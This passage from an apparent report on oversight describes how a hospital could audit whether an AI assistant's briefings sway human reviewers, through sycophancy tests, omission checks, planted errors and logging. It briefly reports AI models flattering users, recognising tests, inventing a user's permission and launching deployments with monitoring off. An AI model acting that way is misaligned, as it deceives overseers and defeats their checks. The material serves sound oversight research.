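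A format may still be unacceptable even if it improves average results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* showed that a display can raise accuracy without helping people spot the assistant's mistakes. Anyone who defends a format because it works should therefore have to show how officers perform with it when the assistant is wrong.

### Would the test condemn most useful advice?

Nearly every helpful briefing includes a recommendation and a figure, and presents its points in some order. If any one of these were enough to invalidate an approval, the hospital could not use briefings, and its officers would have to review 600 pages of logs without help.

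The questions about outcome and correction prevent most of this. Suppose the officer approves 700 changes a year, all from briefings with a marked recommendation and a risk figure at the top. In 120 cases, the decision is close enough for those features to have mattered. In 80 of those, the file contains test results or a pharmacist's opinion that would support approval without the assistant. The hospital then has 40 decisions to repeat, fewer than 6% of the year's approvals.

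If the briefings in those 40 cases gave the officer no real information, about eight of the changes are unsafe, and leaving them in place would cause 72 units of harm. Repeating all 40 reviews would cause at most 40 units, even if each repeat were as bad as a needless refusal. Repeating them is therefore worthwhile if it catches at least five of the eight unsafe changes. These figures are invented, and a more accurate assistant would leave fewer unsafe changes to find, which would weaken the case for repeating the reviews.

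A team that dislikes a refusal could also misuse the test by complaining that the pharmacist's warning was emotionally worded. But "This nearly killed someone" is not an improper influence if it is true. The test should still apply to refusals, since an alarmist briefing can distort judgment as much as a soothing one. The hospital can reasonably deal with doubtful approvals first, though, because they can do more harm.

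The test is hardest on a hospital whose officers keep no notes. Its files would contain almost nothing to offset a slanted briefing, so the officers might need to redo any approval that was a close call. Some of those approvals were probably good decisions, particularly if the assistant is accurate, but the hospital could not show that its officers had added anything to the assistant's judgment.

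## How can improper influence be detected and audited?

The hospital can look for improper influence in the assistant's briefings and in the officer's decisions. It can have the assistant brief the same change a thousand times and compare the results, while the officer decides each change only once and can't forget a briefing after reading it. Tests of the assistant are therefore cheaper and easier to interpret, but they show only which decision its briefings favor. To learn whether the briefings sway officers, the hospital has to study the officers' decisions.

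### Changing what the reader wants

A counterfactual test changes one feature of the input, keeps the facts fixed and checks whether the output changes. A good example is a 2026 test that Stanford Law School describes for what it calls preference sensitivity. The tester twice gives an AI system the same facts and the same neutral task, such as assessing a lawyer's letter. In only one version, the user hints that they hope the letter is wrong. The tester compares the two answers' conclusions, confidence, cited authorities, treatment of unfavourable law and recommended actions. Then the tester changes a fact that should matter, such as whether the client signed the release, and checks how the answer changes.

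That last step catches an assistant that ignores its reader because it ignores everything. The test also treats automatic disagreement as a defect as serious as automatic agreement, and it counts a refusal to engage as an answer.

In the hospital, the tester would vary whether the officer seems to want approval and whether the change passed its tests on children's doses. These invented risk estimates show three possible results.

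| Assistant | Tests passed, neutral officer | Tests passed, hopeful officer | Tests failed, neutral officer | Tests failed, hopeful officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2% | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| Sycophantic | 2% | 2% | 30% | 12% |
| Unresponsive | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The sycophantic assistant looks perfect when the change is good. A tester who used only well-tested changes would miss the problem, so the test cases need to include bad news that the assistant might soften.

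The same method works for other suspected slants. The tester can check for favouritism by labelling the agent's proposal as another company's work. The tester can check for a commercial slant by describing two monitoring tools, then swapping which one is labelled as the product of the assistant's developer. If the assistant keeps recommending the tool labelled as its developer's, even when the other has better test results, the hospital has found a conflict of interest without having to inspect the model's training.

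The tester first has to decide whom the assistant is meant to serve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes an audit procedure that identifies the context, the people served and their best interests before it examines loyalty or care. For the dose checker, the people served are presumably the patients.

Almost any extra sentence can change a model's output a little, so the test also needs a control. *The Price of Agreement* (2026), which tests AI agents on financial tasks, includes personal details about the user that should make no difference. The hospital could add "The officer has worked here for nine years" and count only the change beyond what that sentence causes.

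An assistant isn't always wrong to move towards the user's view either. If the officer points out an error, the assistant should correct it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions, with the user offering no opinion, a correct one or an incorrect one. All the models were susceptible to users' opinions, but the paper argues that a shift is hard to interpret without knowing whether the user was right and whether the model was right to begin with.

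That approach needs questions with known answers, and many oversight decisions have none. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid the problem by pushing a model in both directions. Their score is:

S = log₁₀(share of answers favouring a position when the user leans towards it ÷ share favouring it when the user leans away)

If the assistant recommends approval for 80% of changes when the officer leans towards approving and 40% when the officer leans against, S is log₁₀(2), or about 0.30. A score of 0 means the lean made no difference. On 500 moral disputes from an internet forum, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. A score of 0.52 means the model took a side about 3.3 times as often when the user suggested it as when the user suggested the opposite. Scores were generally higher when users sounded more certain. Telling models not to be sycophantic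 made some less sycophantic and others more so. Most scores fell close to zero when models were given worked examples that led them to consider what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite.

The score is a ratio, so 80% against 40% scores the same as 2% against 1%, and the hospital should look at the raw shares too. The models also had to answer in a single word, which wouldn't show whether a longer briefing was slanted, and a briefing can be slanted in many places without changing its recommendation. An officer's certainty may itself be evidence if the officer has seen something that isn't in the file.

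Stanford Law School recommends repeating the test over many trials and over whole conversations, since a system may pass on one question but drift later on. Repeating the test is easy because a model can write several hundred briefings in an afternoon.

Stopping the model from recognising a test is harder, as the audit of Mythos 5.2 showed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The hospital can make recognition less likely by altering one detail in real past changes and sending them through the normal system on a working day. Even then, a failed test is stronger evidence than a pass, because a model that recognises a test has a reason to behave better than usual but hardly any reason to behave worse.

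### Checking a briefing for omissions

A fact-checker can compare every statement in a briefing with the logs, but an omission leaves no statement to check. To find omissions, somebody has to start from the full record, decide what matters, and then check whether the briefing includes it.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) automate this for hospital records in *OmitEHR*. They trained a model on 5,000 past admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would cover in the summary. For a new patient, the model ranks the sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100. Any that the summary leaves out are counted as possible omissions. The check takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents.

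Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates as clinically meaningful omissions, an average of 5.6 per summary. When a language model judged importance from a prompt, with no training on past summaries, the number confirmed was 83.

But the clinicians often disagreed, and both confirmed only 71 of the 141. So what counts as an omission depends heavily on who is judging, which may be why published rates vary so widely. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites omissions in 3.45% of cases in clinical documentation, while Lin and colleagues cite a study that found them in 47% of emergency department summaries. For a decision like the officer's, the legal concept of materiality gives a narrower standard.

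Lin and colleagues also did not measure how many omissions their method missed. The 100 sentences it checked included only about half of those counted as important, partly because a typical record had more than 200 of them. A model trained on past summaries can also fail to detect omissions that were common in those summaries. If the hospital's pharmacists never used to mention children's doses, a detector trained on their reports would not flag a new report for leaving them out.

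In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) apply the counterfactual method to the source. They replace one fact in it with a plausible alternative, leave the summary unchanged and measure how much less likely the summary becomes under a language model. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't depend on the fact. They caution that the measure responds to wording as well as meaning. The hospital could try a cruder version by changing "failed" to "passed" in a copy of the logs and asking for a new briefing. If the new briefing reads the same, the assistant isn't passing on the result.

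All these methods compare a briefing with a record, so they can't detect that a test was never run. The logs contain no sentence about children's tests to rank or alter, because nobody ran any. To catch such gaps, the hospital still needs a list of facts that every briefing must include.

Much of this checking depends on AI graders, which have their own faults. The labels used to train the omission detector came from a language model that agreed with each clinician less than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.41 to 0.45 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Researchers have also found that graders can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. Bhalla and Gligorić add that sycophancy can affect the grader too. The hospital can test a grader by deleting a material fact from each of 100 good briefings and counting how many deletions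 it detects. The test should also include some unaltered briefings, because a grader that flags every briefing would otherwise appear accurate.

### Randomising what officers see

The hospital can measure how the advice affects officers by randomly varying its timing or wording. It can give half of the officers the briefing before they make an estimate and the other half afterwards. It can also give half a neutral wording and half a favourable wording of the same facts. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the advice.

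Such a trial needs more decisions than people tend to expect. Suppose officers approve 70% of changes with neutral wording and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 80%. The usual formula for the number of decisions in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

Here a is 0.70, b is 0.80 and m is their average, 0.75. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The two terms in the brackets are about 1.20 and 0.51, so n is 1.71² ÷ 0.01, or about 293.

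The two groups need 586 decisions in total, which would take a hospital that reviews 900 changes a year about eight months. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 2,500 decisions, or nearly three years. Small effects are quite likely in some fields. *Man and machine* concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, so a court would learn little from a short trial that found no effect.

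The hospital must also choose whether to randomise changes or officers. Tossing a coin for each change is simplest, but officers carry habits from one change to the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 had dealt with this carryover. They separate four effects. To see how these differ, suppose officers who have never used the assistant catch 80% of unsafe changes, those using it for the first time catch 85%, those who have used it for a year catch 70%, and those who lose it after a year catch 65%.

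| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never | +5 points |
| Habituation | A year's use against first use | −15 points |
| Global | A year's use against never | −10 points |
| Skilling | Losing it after a year against never | −15 points |

If a trial switched the assistant on and off from one change to the next, the officers' catch rate after a year would be something like 70% with the assistant and 65% without it. The assistant would appear to help, even though the officers caught more before they had it. Wang and Baiocchi avoid this problem by assigning each person to a single schedule. Some people always get advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered times.

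That design needs more officers than one hospital is likely to have, so several hospitals would have to pool their results. Each group also needs more than 293 decisions, because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. With 20 decisions per officer and a correlation of 0.05 between them, each group needs about 570.

In every version, the assistant should write a briefing for each change, even when the officer won't see it. Comparing the unseen briefings with officers' decisions shows how often officers would have agreed anyway. If officers follow 96% of the recommendations they see and reach the same conclusion as 90% of those they don't see, only the difference of six percentage points is left to attribute to influence.

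Comparison groups that receive no advice also help when nobody recorded a first estimate. Suppose 40% of officers without advice disagree with a particular wrong recommendation, but only 25% of officers who see it do. Berger and colleagues would infer that the advice swayed 15 of every 40 officers who would otherwise have disagreed, or 37.5%.

A difference in approvals doesn't show which group decided better. That depends on which changes were safe. A change that the officer refuses never reaches the wards, so nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) discusses this as the selective labels problem. The hospital can run refused changes on a test system, but a court that detains a defendant can't find out what that person would have done if released.

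### Planting wrong recommendations

The hospital can also create cases with known answers. It takes a change with a known fault, attaches a briefing that recommends approval, and puts both in the officer's queue.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to use planted flaws to test the people who review the companies' own AI agents. They propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both automatic monitors and human reviewers, and the share of flawed proposals that people override. They cite two American precedents. Airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

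No AI company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, so the process depends heavily on how well those few people review.

A planted fault has to be one that a competent officer could find. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in research designs to test AI reviewers, checks its flaws by showing people the original and altered designs side by side and asking them to choose the sounder one. They then learn where the flaw is and judge whether it was fair and consequential. The hospital could ask pharmacists from another site to check its planted faults in the same way.

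Twenty planted faults would measure an officer's catch rate only roughly. An officer who catches 16 of them has an observed rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

Planted errors also change the behaviour they measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting extra targets helps. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display in ten. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. Later experiments suggested that this happened because targets seemed more common, and that the benefit hardly extended to targets unlike the planted ones.

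Spotting a letter is much simpler than noticing that a briefing has omitted a test. But if the result carries over, planting errors helps officers catch real ones as well as measuring how many they catch, so a hospital that later stops planting them would catch a smaller share than it measured. In that case, the planted errors should also vary, because if every one is a wrong number, officers may get better at spotting wrong numbers without getting better at noticing omissions.

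Planting errors raises ethical problems. A planted change that the officer approves must never reach a patient, so a separate system has to block it after the officer signs. Officers should know that the hospital plants errors, though not which changes contain them. Telling them makes the tests less realistic, but secret tests would damage officers' trust in the hospital, and they need that trust to report their own mistakes. It seems fairest to use the results to improve briefings and workloads first. Airports are stricter, and American screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must take remedial training.

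Planting a false recommendation in a real asylum claim or trial would be much harder to defend, because it could harm the person concerned. Officials can decide invented or closed cases instead. *Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists this kind of test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, among the options organisations should consider.

### Worse judgment or a different threshold?

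Suppose an officer working alone rejects 80 of 100 bad proposals and 20 of 100 good ones. With the advisor, the officer rejects 60 of the bad and 8 of the good. The officer now lets through twice as many bad proposals, which looks like a loss of judgment, but also rejects fewer good ones.

Signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that could have changed. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and read "d-prime", is how well someone tells bad from good. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence of a problem they need before they reject. The formulas are:

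d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of bad proposals the officer rejects, and F is the share of good proposals the officer rejects. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84.

| | Bad rejected | Good rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Officer with advisor | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |

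The officer tells good from bad about equally well in both cases. The advisor's main effect has been to make the officer more willing to approve, so more training in spotting faults would not address the problem.

A laxer threshold is sometimes right, depending on how common bad proposals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the hospital's usual figures, the officer's mistakes when working alone cause 520 units of harm per 1,000 changes (40 unsafe approvals, counted as nine units each, and 160 needless refusals, counted as one each). With the advisor, the total is 784. The hospital would do best with a stricter officer (c of about −0.48), who rejects about 91% of unsafe changes and 36% of safe ones.

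The shift would be worthwhile if fewer than about 6% of changes were unsafe, or if an unsafe approval were less than 2.4 times as bad as a needless refusal. The first could happen if the development team started catching most faults before they reached the officer, and the second if the hospital became able to undo a bad change within seconds. In either case the officer should be less strict, provided somebody has evidence of the improvement and the officer isn't just responding to a reassuring briefing.

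People's decision thresholds also drift without any advisor. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rare, people say "nothing there" more readily, so they catch a smaller share of the targets but also raise fewer false alarms. That makes sense if both mistakes are equally harmful, but a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary bag search.

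With 100 proposals of each kind in each condition, the change in threshold is clear, with a rough 95% range of 0.28 to 0.87. The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is much weaker, because d′ could have risen or fallen by about 0.6. An auditor needs a larger sample to rule out damage to the officer's judgment than to show a shift in threshold. The auditor can get more information from each decision by asking for a rating instead of a yes or no. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) had volunteers rate pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same), which let the researchers calculate d′ and c at each possible cut-off.

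In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They accepted a theme on less evidence than people without AI, although neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who had tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, kept roughly the same threshold as the unaided group. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their thresholds were no more stable.

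Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. That may be too strong for their task. The unaided group was very reluctant to accept a theme, so a lower threshold could have been an improvement. The finding still matters for oversight because a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed the change.

### When the overseer is another AI

Some organisations have one AI system check another's work, and the same analysis applies. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five language models as overseers on 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as low prices and good service. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement. When it broke one, the overseer could always see a customer review that exposed the problem. The researchers varied how much detail the assistant gave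 about its own checking. In the most detailed version, the assistant claimed to have re-examined the requirement that the faulty recommendation broke.

Across 4,551 judgments, overseers caught 99.3% of errors when they saw no account and all of them when they saw the most detailed accounts, so confident accounts did not make them less vigilant. But they also rejected more correct work, with false alarms rising from 39% to 60%. Their ability to tell correct work from errors, measured by d′, stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, so nearly all of the change was in their threshold for rejecting work. The worst model, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Its reported confidence was almost the same when it was wrong as when it was right, so filtering by confidence would not have removed its mistakes. The two Claude models changed much less.

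Many of these rejections happened because the reviews did not identify the restaurant they described. About 60% of the overseers' stated reasons for false alarms mentioned this. Labelling each review with its restaurant cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds, although detailed accounts still made three of the five models more suspicious.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At the hospital, where only a fifth of changes are unsafe, the same rates would raise that threshold to about 60, well above the hospital's ratio of nine. An AI overseer there would do better with short, labelled evidence than with the agent's long account of how careful it had been.

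The five models are no longer the latest, and 19 restaurant tasks are a narrow sample. The more important limit is that the evidence of each error was always visible. The study shows that a persuasive account doesn't make these models ignore evidence they can see, but this finding doesn't cover a briefing that omits a failed test, because the models can't see the missing evidence.

### Why agreement rates mislead

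The easiest figure to collect is how often the officer agrees with the assistant, and a very high rate is a reason to look closer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that somebody who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. This inference holds only over enough decisions. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a run of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no errors, in which case even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to override. If 4% are wrong, a run of 100 has less than a 2% chance of containing no errors, so an officer who overrode nothing should be asked to explain why.

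*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. An officer who knows that the hospital counts overrides can easily make a few just to raise the count. The paper recommends combining the figures with reviews of individual cases, the reasons for rejections and the time people spent.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes British regulators' advice to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The ICO now expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. These logs are useful, but they leave out most compromised judgments, because those usually end in agreement with the AI.

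The hospital should therefore also review a random sample of agreements. A second officer should decide each sampled change from the original logs, without seeing the briefing or knowing the first decision. If the hospital samples 60 of the year's 700 approvals and finds nothing wrong, as many as about 5% of all approvals, or 35 changes, could still be bad. Sampling close decisions more heavily would uncover problems faster, but the hospital would need to correct for the oversampling when it estimates the overall rate.

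Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at patterns over days or weeks and can change the system or the work around it. Most improper influence will be visible only in those patterns, so someone other than the busy officer needs the time and authority to look for it.

### What the hospital must log

None of these checks works without records. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that runs from source data through recommendation and decision to the effects. For the dose checker, the chain would include:

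- the files the assistant could read, in the versions it read
- the model version, the standing instructions, the request and anything the assistant remembered about the officer
- every briefing it produced for the change, including the ones nobody sent
- the officer's own estimate, if they made one before reading the briefing
- what the officer saw, in what order, which files they opened and for how long
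- any correction or outside advice that reached the officer before the decision
- the decision, the officer's confidence, the reasons and who drafted them
- what happened afterwards, including later tests of refused changes

Discarded briefings show whether a team kept requesting new ones until it got the one it wanted, and the order of events shows whether a correction came in time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU AI Act's oversight requirements into audit questions, including how a system logs and traces overrides and whether more than one person oversees each case.

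The assistant and the agent must not be able to edit the log, because either might falsify it. Fable 5.1 invented a quote from a user giving permission, and Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

Logs of human behaviour should be used with caution. A file may be opened but not read, and an officer under surveillance may leave documents open for show. Managers could also use records of reading times to punish slow reviewers, who may be the careful ones. The hospital can reduce that risk by letting auditors see individual records but showing managers only group results.

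### Proving influence on one decision

Even an excellent audit will seldom prove that influence altered a particular decision. An auditor would have to compare how the same officer decided on the same change with and without the briefing, but the officer makes only one of those decisions.

Suppose the wording trial finds that officers approve 70% of changes with neutral wording and 80% with favourable wording. Of every 100 changes with favourable wording, officers approve 80, but they would have refused 30 of the same 100 under neutral wording. The favourable wording therefore changed the outcome for between 10 and 30 of the 80 approvals, or 12.5% to 37.5%. The hospital can be confident that the wording changed some decisions, but any one approval, chosen at random, would more likely than not have been given under neutral wording too. If the hospital had to prove on the balance of probabilities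 that the wording caused an approval before overturning it, every approval would stand.

That is a good reason to ask whether a decision *might* have been different, as English courts do with misleading planning reports. Sometimes the log provides stronger evidence. If the officer wrote down "refuse", then read a briefing with no new evidence and approved ten minutes later, the case for influence is strong. An auditor can also easily establish that a material fact never reached the officer. Having a second officer review the change with a proper briefing will show whether the approval was sound, though not what the first officer would have done.

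Courts can do less of this kind of auditing because judges' deliberations are secret, as the Chubut high court insisted in Payalef's case. But a court administration can test the assistant without questioning any judge. It can check whether the assistant's advice changes with what a judge seems to want, and compare its summaries with the case files. It can also have volunteers decide closed cases with different briefings and publish only group results.

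A record of a judge's own queries is more sensitive. Even if the court kept it sealed until a visible error justified opening it, some judges might switch to a private chatbot, leaving the court with no record. A court that wants logs will therefore have to offer an approved tool that judges would choose anyway.
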